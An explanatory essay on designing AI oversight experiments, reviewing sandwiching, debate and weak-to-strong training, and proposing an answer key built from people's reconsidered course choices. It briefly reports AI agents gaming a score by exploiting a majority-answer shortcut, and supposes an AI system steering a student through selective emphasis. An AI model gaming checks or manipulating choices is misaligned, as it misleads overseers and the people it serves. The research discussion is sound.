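# Designing AI oversight experiments scored against what a person wants on reflection

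## What oversight experiments score today

An oversight experiment tests whether a weaker supervisor, which may be a person or a smaller AI model, can get reliable results from a more capable or better informed AI system. Developers train most AI systems partly on human ratings. People grade or compare a system's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. As AI systems take on work that their raters cannot check, developers need other ways to supervise them, and research on those ways is called scalable oversight.

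The three main designs for oversight experiments are sandwiching, debate and weak-to-strong training. All three need an answer key, the set of judgments that researchers score the results against. The key almost always consists of facts settled beforehand, such as the correct option in an exam question or the output a program should produce. But people also ask AI systems questions whose right answer depends on what they want, such as which evening course to take or whether a treatment is worth its side effects. An experiment on exam questions doesn't show whether the same supervision method would help with these.

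### Sandwiching

The idea of sandwiching comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), a post about language models that contain more knowledge than they readily give out. GPT-3, a leading model at the time, was trained on a vast amount of text about illness, probably enough to give better advice than a sick person would get from strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when asked for advice, it tended to write what a random internet user might have written. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

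Cotra called health advice a "fuzzy" task because no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule gives an adequate training signal for it. In the board game Go, by contrast, the rules determine who won, so a program can train on wins and losses alone. For fuzzy tasks, Cotra suggested placing the model between non-experts, who are less capable than it at the task, and experts, who are more capable. The experts first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback. Researchers then look for a way for the non-experts to match that result. In one example, people who cannot code supervise a model that writes short functions. In another, people who are fluent in only one of two languages supervise a model that translates between them.

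This design uses expert judgment as the answer key. A doctor's opinion of health advice is less clear-cut than the result of a Go game, but it still comes from someone other than the person who asked for the advice.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), a team mostly at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave fixed roles to non-expert participants, a model and experts. The participants understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The participants work with the model, using the technique under study, until they believe the model performs well. The experts take no part until the end of the cycle, when they judge whether the participants succeeded. The participants must therefore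 decide for themselves when to trust the result, as the supervisors of more advanced systems would have to.

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions in their experiment. MMLU contains exam questions from high school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Because both datasets came with correct answers, the team left out the experts and scored everyone against those answers. They acknowledged that this simplification departed from the original proposal.

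Participants who could chat with the model answered 75% of the MMLU questions correctly, against 57% on their own and 66% for the model at its best. On QuALITY, the figures were 77%, 49% and 67%. Published estimates of expert accuracy were 90% for MMLU and 93.5% for QuALITY. These results are dated, since the model is from 2022, and they rest on only four participants per task, after the team set aside one unusually strong participant in each group. The team also showed participants the right answer after every question, so they never had to decide without feedback whether their method had become reliable, which is the hardest part of the job.

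Using labels instead of experts made the first experiment cheap and its scores indisputable. But it also meant that the experiment used tasks with a ready training signal, while Cotra's proposal concerned tasks without one. The participants' notes hint at what the experiment left out. They found the model more helpful with factual questions than with questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it was more likely to make things up.

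### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. In the original version the two may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
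5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The judge does not need to know the answer beforehand. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If one debater makes a false statement, the other can point to the flaw, and the dispute narrows until it reaches something the judge can check. After training, users need only the answers from the second step.

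In the paper's worked example, two debaters argue about a question of preference, where the judge should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each turn raises a consideration the judge had missed and may flip the verdict. Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can rank two destinations once he or she knows the decisive considerations. But the example has no answer key, and an outside observer could not tell from the exchange whether Bali was the right choice for this person.

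Irving and colleagues tested debate on images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to act as the judge, naming the digit from a handful of pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both had to commit to their digit in advance. They then took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest program on 88.9% of images after a six-pixel debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The dataset's labels determined the correct answers, and the experiment used no human judges. The researchers conceded that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

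Researchers usually compare debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. They commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so that a judge who always agrees does no better than chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use, where a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

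Debate studies still use factual answer keys, apart from occasional trials with subjective questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Human participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The share of correct picks rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not rise with consultancy, where it was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The two groups started from different levels, so the finding concerns the change within each group. The 57.6% reached after debate is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

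Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used AI models as judges. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two. The tasks were programming problems, checked against test cases, and logic puzzles, checked against a hidden target grid. Elasky and colleagues chose such tasks because correctness is easiest to measure there. They leave open whether debate would help similarly when no program can check the answer.

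### Weak-to-strong training

Sandwiching and debate aim to help a supervisor judge better. Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor's judgments as they are, errors included, and researchers study what a stronger model learns from them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct labels and called its accuracy the weak performance. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels for new examples, and called the result the weak-to-strong performance. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure the best it could do, which they called the strong ceiling performance. They hoped that the large model, which already contains much of the relevant knowledge, would learn the task the labels were meant to teach without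 copying the small model's mistakes.

The standard measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the weakly trained model closes. In the form that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

In an invented example, an evening college's catalogue records whether each course is open to beginners. A small model that reads only the course descriptions classifies 60% of the courses correctly. A large model trained on the small model's labels reaches 75%, and the same large model trained on the catalogue's entries reaches 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. It would be 0 if the large model had merely copied the small model's labels and scored 60%, and 1 if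 it had reached the 80% ceiling.

Researchers using this design need correct labels to train the weak supervisor, train the ceiling model and score all the results. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that nobody will have such labels for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, but they used them for the experiment. In those first trials, the large model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model on language benchmarks, and much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

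In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine AI agents to work on the problem. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. One of the agents' best ideas then brought no clear gain in Anthropic's production training. Wen and colleagues stress that the problem is "outcome-gradable", meaning that a score on held-out examples shows whether an idea worked. This allowed them to give the problem to agents, but it also allowed the agents to take shortcuts. On mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak supervisor. Agents trying to raise a score could exploit a regularity in any other answer key in the same way, including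 one that people supply.

### Why factual questions won

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the clearest case for factual answer keys, although its definition of alignment has little to do with facts. The article starts from the aim that AI systems should reliably do what people want. Simply asking people is a poor way to find out what they want, because their answers suffer from bias, missing knowledge and limits on how much anyone can work out, and because the right answer sometimes depends on a community's customs. Irving and Askell therefore define an aligned system as one that gives the answer a person would give if they had been shown their biases and had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for actual humans.

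Language models in 2019 could not hold a useful debate, so the article proposed experiments with people in every role. It listed what a suitable task would need:

1. The experimenters know the true answer independently of the debate.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the truth at the start.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A full proof of the answer would not fit within the length of the debate.
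5. The judge can check at least some facts.
6. Liars do not give themselves away, for instance by tone of voice or by taking longer to reply.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically meaningful results.
8. Optionally, the task involves a known bias, so that researchers can see whether debate weakens or strengthens it.
9. Ideally, the task resembles real uses of AI, in ethics as well as in science and mathematics.

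The first requirement is hard to reconcile with the definition of alignment, since nobody has an independent record of what a person would answer with unlimited knowledge and time. Irving and Askell accepted this difficulty because researchers want debate for questions that have no other source of truth. If such a source existed, they could train a model on it directly. But without one, they cannot measure whether debate produced the right answer. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot, and moving to value-laden questions later.

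Convenience was another reason to use exam questions. Nearly everyone accepts their labels, which do not change from week to week. Experiments without human participants are also faster, an advantage that Burns and colleagues claimed for their design.

The argument is sound, but the answer key need not be a fact about the outside world. To score a method of oversight, researchers need a standard that the method did not produce. A fact meets that condition, and so might a judgment that the same person makes at another time, under better conditions and away from the AI system's influence. Irving and Askell came close to this idea when they suggested, as one way to tell good judges from bad ones, comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who had more time to think.

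They also described a partial answer key. In a field experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only whether the name sounded white or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. An experimenter could therefore test whether a debate reduces the influence of the name without knowing the right decision for any applicant.

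### Questions that no catalogue can answer

A considered preference is the choice a person would stand by after adequate time, information and argument, with those conditions stated. Suppose a student at an evening college must choose between Spanish and bookkeeping. She picks Spanish after a first look at the catalogue. She then learns that the Spanish class meets twice a week and that her employer would pay for bookkeeping, and she hears a good case for each. A week later she chooses again, and she keeps to that choice when she hears the strongest objection to it. Her later choice has a better claim than the first to be what she wants, whichever course it favours. She can look up class times in the catalogue, but neither the catalogue nor a careers adviser can settle which course is right for her. The adviser may know which course leads to better pay, but not how much she cares about pay.

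The definition requires stated conditions because no fixed amount of time or information counts as "adequate". An experiment can provide a week and a page of information, but not unlimited time and all the world's knowledge. A considered preference is therefore a limited version of Irving and Askell's ideal, and the two could differ, because a second week or a better argument might change the student's mind again.

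A method of oversight can also do well on facts and badly on preferences. An AI system might get every detail of both courses right, and so earn full marks on a factual answer key, but still talk the student into the one she would come to regret through what it emphasised.

Tasks without clear evaluation criteria remain an open problem for the field. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), a team at the UK's AI Security Institute that includes Irving, place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. People can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, and experts agree on it. It is harder to specify what makes a good output for a fuzzy task, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are still easy to supervise because anyone can do them. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgment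 is systematically flawed. If developers train a system on human approval for such tasks, the remaining errors will be the ones that people do not notice.

Bowkis and colleagues consider AI systems that carry out safety research, where someone must judge how much a set of experiments reveals about the next model. Most of the follow-up studies they propose need a stand-in task with a known ground truth, so the first item on the 2019 list still applies seven years later. They suggest using either a task that a specialist can judge but a layperson cannot, as in sandwiching, or a research problem whose solution appeared after the model's training data ended.

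Neither kind of stand-in helps with the student's choice, because no finished research project contains the answer and no specialist has the authority to overrule her. Only the student herself could fill the expert's role, with more time and better information than she had at first. Before asking her anything, the experimenter has to decide how much time she gets, which information she sees and whose arguments she hears.

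## Specifying the preference to be measured

A hypothetical study illustrates what the experimenter has to decide. An evening college recruits 400 adults and gives each a free place next term on one of the 60 courses in its catalogue. Every participant sees ten pairs of courses, such as Spanish and bookkeeping, and picks one from each pair. The AI system has access to the whole catalogue, including class times, homework and past students' reviews. Participants begin with only the course titles and one-line descriptions.

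Participants choose from the same ten pairs of courses three times. They first make a snap judgment without help, then choose with the AI system's help, using whichever oversight method the experimenter wants to test. A week later they choose again, under better conditions and without the AI system, and these final choices form the answer key. The experimenter scores the method by how often the assisted choices match the final ones. The college then picks one pair at random for each participant and enrols them in the course they chose from that pair in the final round. Because any pair could decide how they spend their evenings, participants have a reason to take all ten seriously.

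### Seven decisions to make in advance

"What the participant wants on reflection" does not tell the experimenter how to obtain the last choice. Seven decisions do:

1. **Whose preference.** A student may choose for herself or for a household that has to manage without her on two evenings a week. The instructions have to tell her which.
2. **Over which options.** Someone who would rather stay at home can still prefer Spanish to bookkeeping. Adding "neither" to the list changes the question.
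3. **At what date.** Before term, she judges by what she expects of a course. In December, she judges by what happened, and her job and friends may have changed too.
4. **With how much time.** This covers both the interval between choices and the minutes of attention within it. A week in which she never thinks about courses adds little.
5. **Which information.** Somebody has to select it. A page that opens with salary figures will draw attention to pay.
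6. **Which arguments.** Their number, length, order and authors can all affect the choice.
7. **Who may take part.** The experimenter decides which adults qualify, and also whom they may consult during the week, such as a partner, a friend or another chatbot.

The experimenter should write these decisions down before the study begins. Otherwise, they could see the results and then choose the version of the key on which a favoured method does best. They should also include the decisions when they publish the results.

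### Facts about a course and what a person wants from it

A choice between courses depends on what someone believes about them and on what he or she wants from them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate the two in a formal model. A person in their model values an outcome by its features. Each feature is present to some actual extent, the person believes it is present to some extent, and the person likes it to some degree. This gives two sums:

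Actual value = sum over all features of (actual amount × liking)

Judged value = sum over all features of (believed amount × liking)

Suppose the student choosing between Spanish and bookkeeping cares about three features. She loses 2 points for each evening a week she gives up, and gains 5 for conversation practice and 4 for a certificate her employer recognises.

| Course | Evenings a week | Conversation practice | Certificate | Total |
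|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, as she believes | 1 | Yes | No | 3 |
| Spanish, in fact | 2 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Bookkeeping, as she believes | 1 | No | No | −2 |
| Bookkeeping, in fact | 1 | No | Yes | 2 |

Based on her initial beliefs, the first student chooses Spanish, which scores 3 points to bookkeeping's −2. Once she has the facts, bookkeeping scores 2 and Spanish scores 1. A second student with the same facts might give conversation practice 7 points instead of 5. Spanish would then score 3, and he would be right to choose it. The facts about the evenings, the practice and the certificate are in the catalogue, but the number of points each is worth depends on the student.

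Scoring the AI system on facts alone would not measure what each participant wants. If participants took a quiz about class times and certificates after using the system, two students could both get full marks even though they should take different courses. Basing the points in the answer key on an average of all participants would not help either, because a third party could look up that average too.

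Some oversight errors are purely factual. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which human raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. The raters wanted the right thing but were mistaken about what they saw, so a better camera angle would have solved the problem. Better observation would not help a student work out how much she cares about conversation practice.

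Lang and Forré also treat a person's likings as fixed in their model, although they allow that the person may not have full access to them. The course study can't take fixed likings for granted, because a week of thinking about courses might change them.

### Choosing the pairs

Irving and Askell's first requirement for a debate task was a true answer that the experimenters already know. A study of preferences has to do without such an answer, but the pairs of courses still have to meet several conditions.

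- **The facts leave the choice open.** In a pilot, 50 people read full descriptions of both courses. If 48 of them choose the same one, the pair is close to a factual question and the experimenter drops it. An even split is not enough, because people who are guessing also split evenly. The experimenter therefore asks the same people again later and checks that most repeat their choice.
- **The facts still matter.** If nobody in the pilot changes their mind on reading the descriptions, the AI system's knowledge of the catalogue gives it little to contribute.
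- **Participants can take either course.** They are free at the right times and have any qualifications the course requires.
- **Participants can understand the difference in the time they have.** A choice between two schools of accounting theory would fail this test for most beginners.
- **Participants care which course they get.** Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, let students revise investment choices that conflicted with each other. When students left a conflict standing, they explained about a quarter of the time that some of the options were equally good to them. The form therefore needs a "no preference" box, and pairs for which many people tick it should go.
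- **A mistake is bearable.** A dull course costs someone a term of Tuesday evenings. A wrong choice of medical treatment could cost far more, so it makes a poor first test of an unproven key.

### Full-information accounts and their critics

Philosophers have long considered the idea that a person's good is what he or she would want with better information. In an influential 1986 version, Peter Railton imagined a counterpart who has full and vivid knowledge of the person's situation and reasons without error. The person's good is what this counterpart would want the actual person to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

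The fully informed counterpart advises the actual person rather than choosing for herself. For example, a fully informed student would already know Spanish and would find a beginners' class dull, but she could still want her uninformed self to take it.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that a person can fully know what some lives are like only by living them, and that knowing one life can rule out knowing another. Nobody can know firsthand both a life of wide travel and the life of someone who has never imagined leaving the village. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a particular life takes particular traits, and that no single personality has them all. Someone who changed enough to appreciate every option might be so different that the actual person would have no reason to take her advice.

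Evening courses raise the same problem on a small scale. A year of life drawing may teach a person to care about drawing, and a year of choir may teach her to care about singing. If she took both, her preference between them might depend on which she took first.

The experimenter can concede most of this. The course study needs only a modest standpoint that the experimenter has described and can reproduce, not one from which every possible life is visible. But the objection still has force, because several modest standpoints may be equally reasonable and lead to different answers. The experimenter can test for this by randomly assigning participants to different but equally fair versions of the materials. If a participant's choice depends on the version, the participant has no single considered preference for the study to find.

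In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why a choice made under the improved conditions, even if they exist, should count for more than the original. People prefer a watch in good working order because there is a correct time, and a good watch is more likely to show it. Someone who thinks a person's good depends on her own attitudes cannot give the same explanation, because on that view there is no independent good for the better conditions to reveal.

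The experimenter can justify correcting the factual part of a choice. A student who picks Spanish believing it meets once a week has chosen a course the college doesn't offer, and correct information makes her choice apply to the real one. The personal part needs a different justification, and the best candidate is the student's own consent. The experimenter can ask her beforehand whether she would want to decide under these conditions, and afterwards which of her choices she wants to count. If she understands the facts and still wants her snap judgment to stand, the experimenter has no good reason to overrule her.

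Experimenters who use reconsidered choices also assume that preferences formed in conditions closer to the ideal have a better claim to guide decisions. Benjamin and colleagues, who cite Railton, make this assumption while accepting that no laboratory reaches ideal conditions. They acknowledge that it may fail, as in the economic theory of the second best, where a partial step toward an ideal can make things worse. For example, a student who has heard three good arguments for bookkeeping and none for Spanish knows more than she did but may make a worse choice.

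### Constructed preferences

A more practical difficulty comes from experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran in the early 1970s. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the riskier one. They seemed to focus on the chance of winning when asked to choose, and on the size of the prize when asked for a price.

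Slovic and others concluded that people often have no ready answer to such questions and construct one on the spot, partly from whatever the question makes prominent. This is most likely when the options are unfamiliar or involve a hard trade-off, and choosing an evening course can involve both. A student might choose Spanish when asked which course she would take, but rate bookkeeping higher when asked to score each course out of ten. She may have had no preference between them before she was asked, so neither answer is necessarily a faulty report of one.

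The week of reflection is a long series of questions, so it may create part of the preference it is supposed to measure. The result still has value, because people regularly form preferences through conversation, reading and experience, and then live by them. But an equally reasonable procedure might have produced the opposite preference, which is a problem if the result is used as an answer key. Economists and psychologists have gathered evidence for fifty years on whether this happens.

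### Experiments on revising inconsistent choices

Much of this evidence comes from a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the version that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the four gambles can be written as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
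| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

People choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Many choose gamble 1, which pays $500,000 for certain, and gamble 4, which offers a chance of $2,500,000. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles. On the other eleven tickets, the two pairs are identical. Savage held that a rational person should ignore the tickets that make no difference, and so should choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. One form of this rule is called the independence axiom. Savage had first chosen gambles 1 and 4. After he laid out the tickets this way, he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original pair of choices was reasonable.

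Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 participants hypothetical gambles of this kind, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. The pattern Savage considered a mistake remained the most common. In a second experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against Savage's rule more compelling, but most of them followed the rule in the Allais problem. The argument a person rates highest is evidently not a reliable guide to what that person will choose.

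In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, which of several rules they wanted to make choices for them. One rule was that if a participant picked A over B and B over C, it would pick A over C. Participants adopted six standard rules, including independence, about 85% of the time, and the opposites of those rules, such as one that would pick C over A, about 10% of the time. They then chose among lotteries for real money, and often broke the rules they had adopted. Whenever they did, the screen showed the rule beside the choices, and they could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both.

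In 468 such conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, left the conflict alone 37% of the time, and did something else in the remaining few. They changed their choices in 66% of conflicts with the rule about A, B and C, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence. Some participants may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, the share they left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

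An online follow-up with 500 people, which concentrated on the independence rule and its opposite, gives a reason to be careful with these figures. People who had adopted independence changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts. The rate was the same for people who had adopted the opposite rule, which has little to recommend it. Those who understood the task less well were more likely to adopt the opposite rule, so confusion probably explains part of this. Even so, people who revise a choice may be going along with whatever is on the screen.

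Researchers still disagree about how far Nielsen and Rehbeck's main result holds. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts it with experiments in which people often stuck to choices that broke a rule, and notes critics' view that the design may overstate how much authority people give to the rules. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* reports that participants adopted the rules less often than in the original experiment, and that when their choices conflicted with a rule, more of them kept the choices and dropped the rule. Benjamin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a general rule looks attractive by itself, and nothing on the screen reminds people why they might want to break it in a particular case. Showing participants only the case for consistency will tend to make their choices more consistent.

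Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not stating any rule. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several formats. For example, they showed a two-stage gamble elsewhere as a single gamble with the same overall chances. If a student chose differently in two formats, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could change either choice, both or neither. To check whether students would revise simply because they were asked, the researchers also showed them some pairs of choices that already agreed. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the exercise.

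Among these 237 students, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. They revised toward consistency in 46.0% of the cases where their choices conflicted, but changed only 1.9% of the choices that already agreed. One kind of inconsistency, in which students chose differently at a later stage when they had also passed up a safe investment earlier, did not decline (13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end). Students seem to have regarded some differences as reasonable and others as mistakes, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to please the experimenters.

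Students can become more consistent without converging on a stable preference. A student could resolve every conflict in favour of safety in one session and in favour of risk in the next. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared each student's choices across two sessions held two to four weeks apart. The initial choices matched 68.1% of the time, and the reconsidered choices matched 72.2%. For students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. Reflection therefore made choices only slightly more stable, and more than a fifth of the reconsidered choices still differed even when the sums were the same. Students also had not finished resolving their inconsistencies, which were still falling after eight rounds of reconsideration.

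The students' explanations support both sides of the debate over constructed preferences. For 45.7% of revisions, they selected "I made a mistake when I first chose", as Savage would have done. For another 38.4%, they selected "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues take this second answer to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better, but students would also be expected to give it if the questions had created the preferences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Benjamin and colleagues did not track how the students later invested real money.

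If the participants in the course study resembled these students, each would make about two of their ten considered choices differently a few weeks later. The true figure could be lower, because people know more about their own evenings than about retirement portfolios and will really attend the course. It could also be higher, because no logical rule settles a choice between Spanish and bookkeeping. Reflection will probably remove many simple mistakes but leave some choices unsettled.

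### The specification for the course study

Kenneth MacCrimmon, who ran one of the earliest of these experiments, discussed the rules with business executives for about half an hour. Later researchers worried that he had steered them, so the course study uses fixed written arguments. Benjamin and colleagues told students on screen that they had chosen one way "but" had chosen another way elsewhere. They regretted the "but", which hints at a mistake, and recommend "and" instead. They also point out that writing down reasons can make people worse at decisions that depend on feeling, so participants in the course study give reasons only after they have chosen. To limit fatigue, the study spreads the last choices over two days.

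With these settings, a participant's considered preference is the course that he or she chooses, for his or her own coming term, under the following conditions:

| Decision | Setting |
|---|---|
| Whose preference | The participant's own. He or she may take family or work into account but does not choose on their behalf. |
| Options | Ten pairs from the 60 courses, all of which fit the participant's free evenings. The form includes "no preference" but not "neither". |
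| Date | Seven and eight days after the snap judgment, and at least two weeks before term starts. |
| Time | Twenty seconds per pair for the snap judgment. At least five minutes per pair for the last choice, with five pairs on each day. |
| Information | One page per course, with the same headings in the same order. College staff write it from the catalogue. Participants answer three factual questions per pair and reread the page if they get one wrong. |
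| Arguments | A case of 150 words for each course, in random order. After choosing, participants read the strongest objection to their choice and may change it. Former students write all of these without seeing the AI system's advice. |
| Who may take part | Adults who have taken neither course in any of their pairs. During the week they may talk to family and friends, but not to any AI system, and they report whom they consulted. |
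| Wording | "Which of these courses do you want to take next term?" on every occasion. |

When a participant ticks "no preference" for a pair, the experimenter leaves that pair out of the answer key, and if the college draws it, a coin toss decides the participant's course. At the end, participants see their snap judgments and their last choices side by side, under neutral labels and in random order, and mark which they want to count. The experimenter reports how often they prefer the snap judgment. If participants often prefer it, the conditions in the table lack the authority that Enoch asked about, and the experimenter should change them before testing any oversight method.

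Under the specification, participants make their last choice without the AI system, but they have already used it a week earlier. If it talked a student into bookkeeping on the first day, she may still favour bookkeeping on the eighth, and her choice would then go into the answer key as her own considered preference.

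## Testing the answer key before testing any oversight method

An answer key can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the AI system. The student may have picked bookkeeping on the eighth day because she was tired, or picked almost at random because she liked both courses about equally. An experimenter who scores an oversight method against such choices will mistake some errors in the key for errors of the method. The experimenter can use pilot studies to find out how serious the problem is, by checking whether participants repeat their choices, whether the AI system's help changes the key, and whether the procedure leads people to the right course when the experimenter already knows which one is right.

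### Repeatability

Retest agreement is the share of choices that a person repeats when asked the same questions again under the same conditions. Suppose 100 adults who will not join the main study make their last choices as the specification describes and repeat them a week later. With ten pairs each, they produce 1,000 repeated choices. If 800 match, retest agreement is 80%, close to the 77.7% that Benjamin and colleagues found for reconsidered investments when the sums stayed the same.

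A perfect method of oversight would score more than 80% against this key, because a mismatch between two choices can come from an error in either of them. Suppose each participant has a stable preference in every pair, and each answer matches it with probability r. Two answers agree if both match the preference, which has probability r², or if both miss it, which has probability (1 − r)². With only two courses to choose from, two misses are the same answer. Retest agreement, A, is therefore:

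A = r² + (1 − r)²

Solving for r gives:

r = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

When A is 80%, r is about 89%. The ceiling on a method's score is therefore about 89%, because a method that always identified the stable preference would match the key that often.

A method that identifies the stable preference with probability m matches the key when the method and the key are both right or both wrong:

Score = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

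A method that is right 75% of the time therefore scores 0.75 × 0.887 + 0.25 × 0.113, or about 69%. One that is right 65% of the time scores about 62%. Errors in the key multiply every difference by 2r − 1, which here is 0.77, so the true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7.7. The sample an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so it must be about two thirds larger. A comparison that would need 240 participants with a perfect key needs about 400 with this one, and slightly more because scores closer to 50% also vary more by chance.

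| Retest agreement | Ceiling | Score of a method that is right 75% of the time | Differences multiplied by | Sample multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 95% | 72% | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 89% | 69% | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 82% | 66% | 0.63 | 2.50 |

Political scientists use the same formula for conjoint surveys, in which people choose between two options, such as candidates or housing developments, that differ in several respects at once. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint studies and asked each respondent the first question again a few moments later. The two answers matched 73.0% to 80.7% of the time, which puts r between 84% and 89%. In another of their surveys, respondents answered simpler questions about party and policy the same way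 87% to 97% of the time after about a week. Choosing between two courses means trading off evenings, cost and interest, so it is probably more like the conjoint questions.

Clayton and colleagues correct for the noise by dividing an observed difference by the factor that shrank it. In the course study, dividing 7.7 points by 0.77 recovers the original 10. The division removes the bias but also enlarges the margin of error, so the experimenter still has to recruit more people. Unreliable keys are also a problem in weak-to-strong training, where they shrink the gap in the denominator of performance gap recovered (PGR).

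Another way to allow for unreliable answers is to divide a score by people's own consistency. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched 68.85% of participants' first answers, while participants' second answers matched 81.25% of their first. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85.

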